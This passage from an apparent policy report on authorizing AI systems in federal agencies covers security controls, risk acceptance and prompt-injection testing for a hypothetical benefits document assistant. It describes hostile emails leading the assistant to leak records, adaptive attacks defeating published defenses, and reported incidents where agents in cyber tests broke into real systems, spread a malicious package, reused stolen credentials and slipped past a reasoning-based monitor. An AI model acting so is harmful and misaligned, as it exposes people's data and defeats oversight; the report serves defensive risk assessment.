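| Point | What the overlay contributes | Example for the document assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Control selection | Controls outside the baseline | The agency adds SC-7(10) (preventing exfiltration) |
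| Parameters | Suggested values for blanks | Staff scan after every significant change to the model (RA-5) |
| Security plan | Advice on applying a control to a model | The plan extends CM-4 (impact analyses) to the assistant's standing instructions |
| Assessment | Details that the assessor can turn into tests | The assessor tries to change the instructions without an analysis |
| Monitoring | When to check a control again | Staff review the assistant's permissions after each retraining |

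Because an overlay's discussion text isn't binding, the security plan determines what the assessor can test. If the benefits agency's plan only repeats CM-4's requirement to analyze changes, the agency could pass by showing its analyses of server updates. If the plan instead requires an analysis of every edit to the standing instructions, the assessor can pick the last five edits, ask for the analysis of each, and count any missing one against the agency.

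Even if the plan omits the advice, the assessor can describe the risk in the report. The official can then make the missing safeguard a condition of the ATO, because the official must judge the overall risk, not just count failed controls.

### Deciding on the document assistant

Suppose the vendor hosts the assistant's model in a Class C service. The assessor finds no problems with accounts, encryption or patches. However, the assistant can search every case file, and the agency has not yet built flow rules for outgoing mail. Testers sent 500 hostile emails to a test copy, and the assistant sent someone's record to an outsider in response to 10 of them, or 2%. (All the figures in this example are invented.)

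If an attacker sent 200 different emails of this kind, the chance of at least one leak would be

1 − 0.98²⁰⁰ ≈ 98%

The official should not authorize the assistant to send mail by itself at that level of risk. Three conditions would make the system safer.

**An employee must approve every outgoing email.** Suppose employees in a trial missed one in 20 of the bad drafts. The chance of a leak from each hostile email falls to 0.02 × 0.05, or one in a thousand, and the chance of at least one leak from 200 emails falls to about 18%. The true figure could be higher, because an attacker can try to make the draft look routine. The condition also has to cover other ways data can leave the system. In the Copilot flaw, data leaked through the web address of an image, so the agency should stop the assistant's answers from loading external content.

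The agency logs each email, the passages the assistant retrieved, its draft and the name of the employee who approved it. The agency can use these logs to trace the cause of a leak, but not to prevent one. The logs will contain claimants' details, so they need the same protection as the case files.

**A retest after each model update.** Before employees use a new version, testers send another 500 hostile emails. The official could set a limit of 20 leaks. A version that still leaked 2% of the time would almost never exceed the limit, while one that leaked 5% of the time would exceed it about four times in five. Some of the emails should be new attacks written for the new version, because CAISI's tests showed how much attackers gain by adapting. The contract should require the vendor to keep the old version running until testers finish.

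A determined attacker's 18% chance of success is still high when the assistant can search everyone's files, so the official should also require the agency, before launch, to limit each search to the current case. This is ordinary engineering work. The official could then reasonably sign a one-year ATO with the three conditions and the following POA&M.

| Weakness | Related control | Planned action | Date |
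|---|---|---|---|
| Employees miss some bad drafts | The agency's own requirement | Make recipients and attachments more prominent on the approval screen, then repeat the trial | February 26, 2027 |
| No record of where the vendor's training data came from | SR-4 (provenance), which the agency added | Get the agency head's approval to request it | March 31, 2027 |
| No flow rules for outgoing mail | AC-4 (information flow enforcement) | Label the data and enforce the rules in software | June 30, 2027 |
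| The model follows some hidden instructions | The agency's own requirement | No known fix; limit the harm through the conditions | Review every six months |

Once an assessor has tested the flow rules, the official could let the assistant send standard answers without approval. Employees would then have more time to check unusual answers.

### A weakness with no fix date

The last entry in the table is awkward because a POA&M is supposed to list fixes and dates. DoD's guide describes two different ways to use a POA&M. One passage requires programs to track the unmitigated risks that tailoring creates and close them through the POA&M. Another allows an official to deploy a system with risks that the program can't remove, if the POA&M justifies the decision. Only the second approach works for prompt injection, because the agency can't close the entry while it keeps using the model on outside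 mail.

FedRAMP's *Vulnerability Detection and Response* (2026) distinguishes mitigation, which reduces the risk from a vulnerability, from remediation, which removes it. The benefits agency can set firm dates for mitigation, such as building the flow rules, and state openly that it has no date for remediation. If the system owner instead wrote down a distant remediation date and extended it every year, the POA&M would look complete, but officials would learn to ignore its dates, including the ones the owner could meet.

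The entry then needs a review date and conditions for changing the decision. For example, the official could decide in advance to suspend the assistant after a failed retest or a confirmed leak. Without such conditions, the six-month review could easily become a formality.

FedRAMP's reports on cloud services will only partly help. FedRAMP's *Vulnerability Evaluation and Reporting* (2026) recommends that agencies normally review only overdue and accepted vulnerabilities above a certain level of potential impact, with exceptions for higher-risk systems. These rules become mandatory for certified services by December 7, 2026 (FedRAMP, 2026). A vendor might regard prompt injection as a normal limitation of language models and never report it as a vulnerability. The agency should therefore keep its own entry for prompt injection even if the vendor's report doesn't list it.

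### Decisions on real systems

The largest defense example is GenAI.mil, which the Defense Department launched in December 2025 for more than 3 million service members, civilian employees and contractors. The platform started with Google's Gemini, and the department added versions of ChatGPT and Grok on August 31, 2026. Both had cleared Impact Level 5, the department's highest level for sensitive unclassified data, according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026). *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) reported that ChatGPT's approval followed months of security testing.

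An impact level shows how sensitive the data in a cloud environment may be, but it doesn't measure how often a model will follow instructions hidden in a document. When an office connects a model to its own files and tools, it creates new risks that its authorizing official has to consider separately.

Which models are available also depends on factors other than security testing. The department had planned to add Anthropic's Claude, but it and Anthropic could not agree on contract terms about mass surveillance and lethal autonomous weapons. The department then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. In late August a federal judge ruled that the designation was "illegal and baseless", Vincent reports.

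On the civilian side, Perplexity was the first company to earn a Class C certification under the full 2026 rules and the 20x process. *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full 'Class C' certification* (Will, 2026) reported in November that GSA and the Department of Agriculture could now use Perplexity's search and answer service. ChatGPT had a Class C certification from the pilot phase, Gemini for Government had a Class B one, and Anthropic had begun the process.

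ChatGPT also shows how quickly a model can change inside an approved service. OpenAI (2026) announced its FedRAMP Moderate approval on April 27, when GPT-5.5 was among the available models. By August 4, agencies could use GPT-5.6 models through the same service. *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use* (Kelley, 2026) reports that one of those models had been involved in an autonomous cyberattack a few weeks earlier. An agency that tested its system in May could have been running a model it had not tested by August, unless its ATO required a retest.

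FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notification* (2026) has providers sort changes into categories such as routine, adaptive and transformative. Only a change of certification class needs a new assessment under separate rules. An agency should not rely on the provider's category to decide whether to retest, because a new model might be a modest change to the cloud service but behave very differently when it processes the agency's mail.

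### What the recent defense reforms change

The Defense Department is also changing how it assembles packages. DoD's 2025 *Cyber Security Risk Management Construct* arranges the framework's seven steps into five phases, from design to operations. It relies more on automated monitoring, with dashboards and alerts, and a watch officer can disconnect a system that poses a high risk. In 2026 the department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, said the overhaul would make it a basic principle that officials reuse one another's evidence, according to GovCIO Media's *Pentagon CIO Says RMF, ATO Reforms Underway*.

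The construct does not mention AI. Continuous monitoring suits models that change often, but only if the dashboard measures the right things. A dashboard that tracks patches and settings would show nothing unusual if a model update made an assistant twice as likely to obey hostile emails. The program would have to add its own measure, such as how often the assistant leaks data in a weekly test.

DoW's *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), a Defense Department instruction that took effect on September 8, has more direct effects on packages:

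- All software on the department's networks needs machine-readable evidence of its components, how developers built it and its security. The same evidence feeds into the Assess Only review.
- Software teams must record the AI models, versions and significant datasets they used to generate or test code, and include the record in the evidence package.
- A person must approve any AI-generated change to functions that are critical to security or safety.
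- AI tools for developing the department's own software must have been built to the requirements in its AI guide and have formal cybersecurity approval.

The last rule makes an otherwise voluntary guide binding for one group of tools. Exactly what those tools must do is unclear, because the guide lets programs choose the controls that are appropriate and feasible. A vendor and an official could read the same tables and disagree about whether a coding assistant qualifies.

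The instruction also tells authorizing officials to accept the standard evidence from software platforms instead of repeating assessments. This makes sense for a list of components, which stays the same wherever the software runs, but the results of prompt injection tests depend on the files and tools the model can access. An official could reuse another office's component list and code scans for a chatbot, but should ask for new prompt injection tests if the chatbot can now send email.

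Officials may also see more AI-generated evidence. The Army's Project Gatekeeper, which went live on October 23, 2026, is meant to speed up approval of vendors' software. Mitchell (2026), in *As Project Gatekeeper goes live, Army plans integration with frontier AI models*, reports that the Army will soon use advanced AI models in security testing. These models could probably check far more code than human testers. But some of the files they read will come from the vendors under review, so the testing system needs its own protection against instructions hidden in them.

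## Can meeting the controls show that an AI system is secure?

No, meeting the controls shows only that an agency has put its chosen safeguards in place and that they work as described. Several attacks on machine learning, including evasion and prompt injection, have no known sufficient safeguard, so a system can pass its whole assessment and still be vulnerable to them. An official can still reasonably authorize such a system, but the justification has to rest mainly on how little harm a successful attack could do.

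### The missing step

Suppose the benefits agency adds a filter that looks for hidden instructions in incoming email. The assessor confirms that every email goes through the filter, then sends it 50 known hostile emails. The filter blocks all 50, so the control passes.

To conclude that the assistant is secure, the official must also assume that a filter working as described stops the attack. The equivalent assumption is sound for many ordinary threats. If the agency encrypts a laptop's disk properly, for example, a thief without the key can't read the files. Whether the assumption holds for prompt injection is an open research question. The 50 emails don't settle it, because an attacker can write another one designed to get past the filter. A more careful assessor wouldn't settle it either, because the assessment only checks whether the safeguard matches its description in the security plan.

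### Twelve defenses against attackers who adapt

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defenses, some against prompt injection and some against jailbreaks. Most had reported attack success rates near zero, usually against a fixed list of known attacks. The researchers instead used adaptive attacks, which repeatedly propose an input, score the system's response and improve the input.

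| Type of defense | Defenses tested | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions or markers in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Above 95% for all three |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 96% to 100% |
| A separate model that filters text | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | Above 90% for the first three, 71% for PIGuard |
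| A secret check that the attacker does not know | Data Sentinel, MELON | Data Sentinel failed every time; 76% for MELON, or 95% when the attacker knew its design |

The contrast was clearest for MetaSecAlign, against which fixed attacks from the AgentDojo benchmark succeeded 2% of the time and adaptive attacks succeeded 96% of the time. Nasr and colleagues also ran a competition with more than 500 people and $20,000 in prizes, and the participants beat every challenge.

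These figures show that someone can break the defenses, but they don't measure how often a stranger's email would. The researchers had plenty of computing power and saw the result of each attempt. An outsider writing to the benefits agency would get much less feedback, though they could practice on the same vendor's commercial model. Practicing on a different model may not be enough. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) found that attacks built on small open models did not transfer to GPT-5. An attacker that could query GPT-5 directly succeeded within four attempts in 30% of cases.

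The gap between fixed and adaptive attacks is sometimes narrower. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), the highest success rate against a small model, averaged over several defenses, rose from 21.7% with fixed attacks to 41.8% with adaptive ones.

### Stronger models, stronger attackers

Models have since become much harder to fool. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) report that fewer than 1% of attacks reused from a public competition now work on recent Gemini models and some Claude models. They then built a stronger attacker, in which 16 AI agents share notes and together make up to 320 attempts. In each of 100 scenarios, the attacker tried to trigger a random and usually harmless action, such as making a tutoring assistant record someone's blood pressure.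 This tested whether a model obeys outsiders, separately from whether it recognizes harm.

When weaker Gemini models ran the attack, Gemini 4 Argon resisted 150 attempts in all or nearly all scenarios. When Gemini 4 Argon ran the attack, the defending copy resisted 150 attempts in 87 scenarios and 320 attempts in 66. Three open-weight models (Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash) each resisted in only one scenario. Kurakin and colleagues had switched off the safeguards that Google runs outside the model, so the Gemini results understate how well a complete product would do.

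A resistance score therefore measures how well a particular model resists a particular attacker. If an official signs a one-year ATO based on a perfect score, that score may be outdated long before the year ends, even if the agency changes nothing, because attackers may have better models by then.

### Theoretical limits

Vassilev and colleagues review several results that suggest the problem goes beyond weak defenses. One shows that detecting adversarial examples is as hard as classifying them correctly, so an agency can't avoid the difficulty by putting a detector in front of the model. Another finds that if a model has any probability of producing an unwanted behavior, some prompt can trigger it. Training that makes the behavior rarer without removing it therefore leaves the model open to attack.

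Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) argue in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* that the right decision often depends on context that an attacker can fake. A claimant's real lawyer and an impostor may send the benefits agency the same request for a file. If the assistant accepts the request, the impostor can get the file, and if it refuses, it turns away the lawyer.

On June 9, 2026, NIST announced a mathematical proof that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every hostile prompt. The proof adapts Kurt Gödel's 1931 incompleteness theorem, which shows that no finite set of rules can prove every mathematical truth. Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, assumes at first that prompts can be of any length and that computing power is unlimited. A policy Π blocks an infinite set of prompts, and a checker C accepts a statement T only if T is true and C can verify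 a proof p of it. The main theorem is that for every checker there is a true statement T such that

C(T, p) ≠ 1 for every proof p

The proof uses statements of the form "every program that outputs x is longer than n", where x is a blocked prompt and n is a number.

1. Only finitely many programs have length n or less, and each outputs at most one prompt. The policy blocks infinitely many prompts, so the statement is true for infinitely many of them.
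2. Suppose the checker could verify the statement for some x. A program could then search through all blocked prompts and all proofs, stop at the first verified case and output that x.
3. The only part of this program that grows with n is the number n itself, which takes about log₂ n bits to write. For large n, the program is much shorter than n.
4. A program shorter than n would then output x, which contradicts the statement. The checker can therefore never verify it.

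A second theorem applies the argument to models with a limited context window, the amount of text they can read at once. Far too many prompts fit in such a window for anyone to test them all.

Vassilev concludes that some hostile prompts will evade any policy, but the theorem alone doesn't establish this. The statement that the checker can't verify is about the length of a computer program, not whether a prompt is hostile, and the policy already blocks the prompts in the proof. A system that accepted only ten fixed questions and blocked everything else would meet the theorem's assumptions, yet no hostile prompt could get in. For assistants that accept free text, the experiments are better evidence than the theorem that hostile prompts will keep getting through.

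The theorem doesn't give an attack method or a success rate for a deployed system. It also doesn't undermine limits that hold whatever the model writes, such as a recipient fixed in the mail software. Dongol's proof about withdrawing an agent's tools is also compatible with NIST's, because his method doesn't depend on recognizing hostile instructions.

NIST's practical advice is sound with or without the theorem. NIST recommends constant red-teaming (having testers act as attackers), continuous updates, and preparation for quick recovery. The aim is to make finding a new exploit require more resources than attackers have.

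### What 300 clean tests show

Suppose testers send the document assistant 300 hostile emails and none succeeds. If the true success rate is p and the tests are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Setting that equal to 5% gives the usual 95% upper bound:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 1%

A rate above 1% would have produced at least one success more than 95% of the time. The true rate could be zero, but the tests can't rule out a rate just under 1%. With more tests, this upper bound is roughly three divided by the number of tests.

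| Tests with no success | 95% upper bound | Expected successes in 10,000 hostile messages at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

To keep the chance of even one success in 10,000 messages below 5%, the agency would need about 584,000 clean tests.

The calculation also assumes that real attacks resemble the test emails, but attackers have reason to make theirs different. If the 300 emails were rewordings of ten basic attacks, they might be little more informative than ten tests, for which the upper bound is 26%. An attacker who finds a working email on the 150th try can also resend it, so later emails are more likely to succeed. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) found in *GPT-Red* that an attacker who learns from each attempt succeeds more often than one who makes the same number of independent attempts.

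The results for Gemini 4 Argon show that the upper bound can be much too low when the test uses a weak attacker. A tester who used such an attacker and saw no successes in 100 scenarios would have reported an upper bound of about 3%, but the strongest attacker succeeded in 13% of scenarios with the same number of attempts per scenario.

Assuming that attempts are independent can also exaggerate the risk. In tests of Claude Opus 4.5, a single attempt succeeded 4.7% of the time. If attempts were independent, 100 of them would have a 99% chance of at least one success. The measured figure was 63%, probably because some goals were much harder to achieve than others. The estimate that 200 emails would give a 98% chance of a leak from the document assistant relies on the same assumption, so it is only a rough guide.

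A clean result can also mean that the attack software didn't work. *RAISED*, a 2026 paper on training models to resist prompt injection, describes an adaptive attack that found no partial successes to build on against most of the models and defenses tested, so it could not improve its attempts. The paper does not count these failures as evidence of robustness. The benefits agency could check for this problem by running the same attack on a copy of the assistant with its defenses removed. If the attack fails there too, the test provides almost no evidence about the defenses.

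### How well do the replies hold up?

An authorization to operate (ATO) doesn't promise that attacks will fail, but an official has to know roughly how large a risk is before accepting it. If the package for a product built on MetaSecAlign had reported only that fixed attacks succeeded 2% of the time, the official would have accepted a very different risk from the one that adaptive attackers posed. The official can judge the risk only if the package explains who did the testing and how hard they tried.

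Ordinary software also has unknown flaws, and agencies run it anyway. In the announcement of his proof, Vassilev points out two ways language models differ. The first is that finding an unknown flaw in ordinary software has often taken the resources of a nation-state, while anyone can try new wording on a language model. In their public competition, Dziemian and colleagues found that successes rose roughly in proportion to attempts, with no sign that the participants were running out of ideas. The second difference is that a patched model may still fall for a reworded attack.

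**Controls limit the damage even when they can't prevent the attack.** The evidence for this reply is better, though still thin. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) tested Progent, which checks each of an agent's tool calls against fixed rules. Progent cut the attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack written with Progent in mind did no better (2.6%). The test was small, with a weak model and one handwritten attack. Narisetty and colleagues warn that the evidence for other designs of this kind, including CaMeL and FIDES, comes mostly from fixed attacks.

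*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports on more than 20,000 adaptive attacks. Every defense that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed, while a filter in ordinary software let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. Case files are probably harder to protect, because a filter can't list every sentence that would identify a claimant.

This reply also doesn't cover systems whose output is the decision itself, such as a forgery checker. A wrong answer from such a system does its full damage unless a person or another system checks it.

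**Monitoring and updating can replace a one-time verdict.** Updates do improve resistance to attack. Against the strongest attacker in Kurakin and colleagues' tests, resistance to 150 attempts rose from 3% for Gemini 3.6 Flash to 87% for Gemini 4 Argon. Wallace and colleagues report that OpenAI has used automated attackers to train every production model since GPT-5.2, but they still consider robustness "far from solved".

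However, an agency that rents a model has to wait for the vendor to update it. The agency also has to notice the attack, and many attacks leave no sign in the model's final answer. No update can recover a claimant's medical record once someone has mailed it to a stranger. Monitoring is therefore a reasonable main safeguard for errors the agency can reverse, such as a misfiled letter, but disclosures require limits that apply before the message goes out.

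### Other kinds of evidence

A standing red team would give the official newer evidence than a test at launch. The control that fits best is CA-8 (penetration testing), which is in NIST's high baseline but not the moderate one. Its enhancement for red-team exercises, CA-8(2), isn't in any baseline. The agency decides the details of both, so an annual test of the firewall could satisfy CA-8 without anyone attacking the model.

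The benefits agency could require a test every three months and after each model update. The report should record how many attempts the testers made, what feedback they got, how much they knew about the defenses, which AI models they used and whether people took part. In 2025, on a selected set of challenges, Nasr and colleagues' human participants collectively succeeded every time, while their automated search succeeded 69% of the time. By July 2026, in another set of scenarios, GPT-Red was finding more working attacks than people were. A team that keeps using last year's methods could therefore report that security is improving while the real risk is growing.

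**An assurance case** is a written argument that a system has a particular property, with evidence for each step. Safety engineers use assurance cases for railways and nuclear plants. For the document assistant, the claim might be that an outside email is unlikely to make the assistant send one person's record to someone else.

| Step in the argument | Evidence | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
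| Data can leave only through the mail gateway | Attempts to connect to other addresses | An answer that loads an image from an outside website |
| The gateway sends only the exact text and recipient that an employee approved | Code review, and a test program that always tries to send something else | A bug, or an attachment that the approval screen does not show |
| Employees reject most bad drafts | A trial with planted drafts | Drafts that an attacker has made to look routine |
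| The assistant can open only the current case | Searches for other people's files | Another person's details inside the case file |

No step in this argument depends on the model resisting hostile instructions. If the agency later wanted the assistant to send mail without approval, it would have to replace the second and third steps. It could use flow rules in software, but not a claim that the model ignores hostile emails, because the testing evidence is too weak. A list of controls would not show that difference, since most of the same controls would still pass.

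An assurance case can also persuade people of something false. The people who write it choose the claims and may not think of the image loophole. The assessor, or someone else with no stake in the launch, should therefore try to find a flaw in each step. Writing and checking the argument takes skilled staff, so an agency might reserve it for systems that can cause serious harm.

Limits on use give the firmest assurance because they don't depend on predicting attacks. An assistant that can open only published leaflets can't reveal a case file, even if an attacker fully controls the model, but it is much less useful. For a forgery checker, the agency could have an examiner inspect every document behind a payment above $5,000, even those the checker passed. A forger could still get smaller payments, but the agency would lose no more than $5,000 on each one.

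## Should a security authorization also cover reliability and bias?

An authorizing official should see evidence about an AI system's reliability and bias, but someone who understands the work the system does should usually judge that evidence and sign for it. Agents are a partial exception because an agent that exceeds its limits can breach security even without an attacker, so the official has to consider how it behaves.

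### What the official is responsible for now

Under the Defense Department's AI guide, authorizing officials "are not responsible for model performance", although performance figures should inform their decisions. But DoD doesn't fully separate security from performance. It lists bias and drift alongside poisoning as threats to a model in use, and it wants the model's test results in the authorization package. The official for the satellite labeling system would therefore see how often the model mislabels hospitals. A high error rate could be a reason to refuse authorization, but the guide sets no maximum rate.

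NIST's taxonomy of attacks leaves out unintentional errors, but its January outline for predictive AI includes some of them. In its entry for CM-4 (impact analyses), NIST warns that a small configuration change could introduce bias or drift or make outputs less accurate, and it extends the analysis to the model's behavior. The entry for SA-15(1) (quality metrics) mentions acceptable levels of reliability, but only as benchmarks for resisting attacks. Another entry covers a model that, without any attacker, overloads its own system through uncontrolled retraining.

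If the benefits agency wrote the CM-4 advice into its security plan, an assessor could check whether staff had analyzed a change's effect on bias. But NIST gives no standard for how much bias is acceptable, so the agency could satisfy the control even if a careful analysis found a serious problem.

### Who handles reliability and bias?

At the Defense Department, this work falls mainly to testers and to the teams that build and use the model. Under the department's test and evaluation instruction, DoDI 5000.89, a team must show that its model performs within accepted limits. The AI guide refers programs to the Responsible AI Toolkit, a 2023 collection of advice and tools, for guidance on performance expectations and on who decides when to retrain a model.

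DoD's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09, sets rules for autonomous weapons. In a letter quoted in DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), Senator Ruben Gallego wrote that the directive's reviews ensure that a weapon works as intended and is suitably robust to adversarial manipulation. The department therefore already reviews its most dangerous systems for reliability and security together.

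For civilian agencies, the main rules are in OMB memorandum M-25-21, which requires minimum safeguards for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI that could significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such a system before deployment, assess its impact, monitor it for harmful effects, train its users and give people a way to appeal. These duties are separate from the authorization to operate (ATO), so an agency can have a valid ATO for a system and still break OMB's rules.

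The deadline for these safeguards was April 3, 2026, and compliance was uneven, according to FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. The Department of Veterans Affairs reported on the safeguards for all 90 of its deployed high-impact uses. NASA had not completed an independent review of its only deployed high-impact use. The Energy Department reclassified two uses of Microsoft's Copilot as not high-impact, which exempted them. The reclassification may have been correct, but it shows that an agency can avoid the safeguards by reclassifying a use.

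Hiring is a harder case. In August the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) advised agencies that AI used to help evaluate job applicants usually isn't high-impact, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). OPM reasons that the AI isn't the "principal basis" for a decision if an official independently reviews the supporting data and the logic before adopting the result. This reasoning fits a tool that summarizes resumes for a manager who reads them anyway, but it fits NIST's recruitment example less well, because there the model does the initial screening and an official may never look at the people it rejects. If an agency still classified that model as not high-impact, neither OMB's safeguards nor the model's ATO would require a test for bias. Employment discrimination law would still apply, but mostly after applicants had already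 been harmed.

In federal policy, "bias" can also mean a lack of ideological neutrality. A July 2025 executive order and a December 2025 OMB memo call for the language models that agencies buy to be truthful and ideologically neutral. A model could meet both requirements and still make more mistakes on letters written in Spanish than on other letters.

### Which rules are in force?

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) changed the rules for national security systems on June 5, 2026. It rescinded President Biden's memorandum on AI in national security and the guidance issued under it. The privacy group EPIC argues in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI* that the old framework set out concrete steps to protect people's rights, while the new memorandum gives agencies little idea of how to do so.

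The president also ordered that Directive 3000.09 be updated within 90 days and reviewed yearly after that. Gallego (2026) warned that a rushed revision could shorten testing.

| Rule | What it covers | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| DoDI 5000.89 | Testing of defense systems | Cited as current in the July 2025 AI guide |
| Responsible AI Toolkit | Performance and responsible use of defense AI | Also cited in July 2025; current status unclear |
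| Directive 3000.09 | Autonomous weapons | Update was due September 3; no new version appears to be public |
| NSPM-11 | AI in national security | In force; a governance policy for these systems was also due September 3 |
| M-25-21 | High-impact AI at civilian agencies | In force |
| "Unbiased AI" rules | Language models that agencies buy | In force |

The toolkit's status is uncertain because, in August 2026, the department's AI office did not list it among the risk management resources on the *Pathway to AI Readiness* page. The omission is weak evidence that the department has dropped the toolkit, since the page still listed the national security framework that the president had rescinded in June. A program that relies on the toolkit should ask the office whether it still applies.

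### The case for one decision

The best argument for a single decision is that security and accuracy can conflict. Adversarial training, for example, often makes a model less accurate on ordinary inputs. Suppose the labeling office has photos of 400 hospitals, and an enemy alters the roofs of k of them. (The figures are invented.)

| | Errors on ordinary hospitals | Errors on altered hospitals | Expected errors among 400 |
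|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1% | 8% | 4 + 0.07k |
| Hardened model | 2% | 2% | 8 |

If the enemy alters 20 roofs, the original model makes about 5.4 errors and the hardened one makes 8. Hardening reduces the total only if the enemy alters more than 57 roofs. A security official who saw only the third column would choose the hardened model, and a tester who saw only the second would choose the original, so someone has to look at both and estimate how likely an attack is. That person also has to consider that an error from an attack might do more harm than a random one, because the enemy would choose which hospitals to alter.

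Errors and attacks also have some of the same causes. A model that has learned to recognize hospitals by their pale roofs will fail when it snows, and an attacker can exploit the same weakness by painting roofs. Tests for one problem can therefore help find the other, but neither kind of test can replace the other. The forgery checker, for example, handled random noise well but failed against a deliberate change of the same size.

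A further argument, that "integrity" already means trustworthy output, is less convincing. Under FIPS 199, a loss of integrity requires unauthorized changes or destruction, and an unintended error by the model is neither. The White House also lists integrity and reliability as separate goals in NSPM-11 and defines AI security by confidentiality, integrity and availability alone. However, security controls have always covered accidents as well as attacks. An alternate storage site, for example, protects against floods. Since the official already accepts the risk of accidents to the servers, leaving out the model's accidental errors is somewhat arbitrary.

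### The case for keeping them apart

Most assessors know how to test permissions and network rules, but judging bias takes different skills. Suppose the benefits agency's mail filter wrongly holds back 2% of letters in English and 8% of letters in Spanish. If a tenth of the letters are in Spanish, the overall error rate is

0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 8% = 2.6%

An assessor might accept 2.6% without asking for the figures by language. Even with those figures, deciding whether the difference between languages is acceptable requires knowing civil rights law and what happens to someone whose letter arrives late, and a security assessor is unlikely to know either.

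Approvals could also take longer. Agencies had a year to put OMB's safeguards in place, and several missed the deadline. If an ATO had depended on those safeguards, agencies might have had to stop using some systems, including useful ones with no security problem. Officials would then be under pressure to accept weak evidence about bias, or to classify more systems as low-risk.

Important findings can also be easier to miss in a larger package. If the plan of action and milestones (POA&M) lists 40 kinds of letters the assistant answers badly, an official might overlook the one entry about the assistant's access to every case file. Separate lists for security and performance would mostly solve this.

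The worry about duplicated testing is easier to answer, because the accuracy test results are already in the package and the security assessor doesn't need to repeat the tests. Duplication becomes a problem only if the assessor also has to judge whether those tests were good enough.

### When an agent does harm with no attacker

The division between security and reliability works worst for agents. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. In each test, the model had to find a hidden piece of information in a fictional network. The model was told in its prompt that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Nobody had hacked the models or planted instructions for them.

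The models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real:

- Claude Opus 4.7 recognized a real company but assumed that it was part of the exercise, and took data from it.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public repository. Fifteen real systems ran the package, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.
- An internal research model stopped once it concluded that its target was real, although in most reruns it carried on.

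Anthropic's explanation of the incidents changed over the summer. In July, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described the first three as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models. By the end of August, *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blamed both operational security and the models' behavior. The September assessment identified two faults in the models: biased reasoning about whether the targets were real, and recklessness in pursuing a task. When researchers edited the record to make it clearer that the internet was real, Mythos 5 usually continued, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.

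An agency that sent security and reliability problems to different offices would have struggled to decide which office should handle these incidents. Even the developer needed weeks to work out what had gone wrong.

Several existing controls would have applied if the tests had taken place on a federal system.

| Control | In the moderate baseline? | What it could have done | What it could have missed |
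|---|---|---|---|
| SC-7(5) (deny by default) | Yes | Blocked the open internet connection | Harm during a test that needs the internet |
| SA-9 (external services) | Yes | Required the company that built the tests to show that they were isolated | A connection that neither company checked |
| SI-4(2) (automated monitoring) | Yes | Alerted staff to outside connections during runs of 10 to 34 hours | Actions that a monitor wrongly judges harmless |
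| AC-6 (least privilege) | Yes | Limited the accounts and tools the model started with | Use of passwords taken from other organizations |
| SC-7(10) (preventing exfiltration) | No | Flagged unusual outgoing data | A malicious upload containing none of the owner's data |
| SI-17 (fail-safe procedures) | No | Stopped the run when the model contacted an unlisted address | Failures that nobody had listed |

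Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents, which supports addressing them through ordinary security controls. Monitoring is a less certain safeguard. Anthropic's new live monitors reliably caught the behavior in tests, but a monitor that read the models' reasoning afterward missed the Mythos 5 incident because it classified the targets as simulated based on that reasoning. An agency should therefore base its alerts on what an agent does, such as contacting a new address, rather than on the agent's explanation.

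Isolation isn't always possible. In a separate test, the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). SC-7(5) would not have stopped these actions if its list of permitted connections had included the whole internet.

None of the six controls measures whether a model stays within its limits. Anthropic has tried to measure this in a simulated version of the test. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. These rates would greatly overstate the risk from the document assistant, because the models were instructed to carry out cyberattacks and ran without their usual safeguards. Anthropic considers such behavior unlikely in ordinary use.

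The benefits agency could run its own smaller test. It could give a copy of the assistant a task that the copy can't finish with its own permissions, leave an administrator's password in a nearby file and count how often the copy uses the password. The result belongs in the security evidence even though no attacker is involved, because using the password would breach access controls. Before the test, staff should confirm that the copy can't reach the real mail gateway.

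### Three ways to divide the decision

| Arrangement | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Separate approvals | Each official judges a familiar subject | Nobody has to weigh accuracy against security |
| One package with two signatures | Both officials see the same evidence about the same version of the model | They may disagree, so the agency needs a way to settle it |
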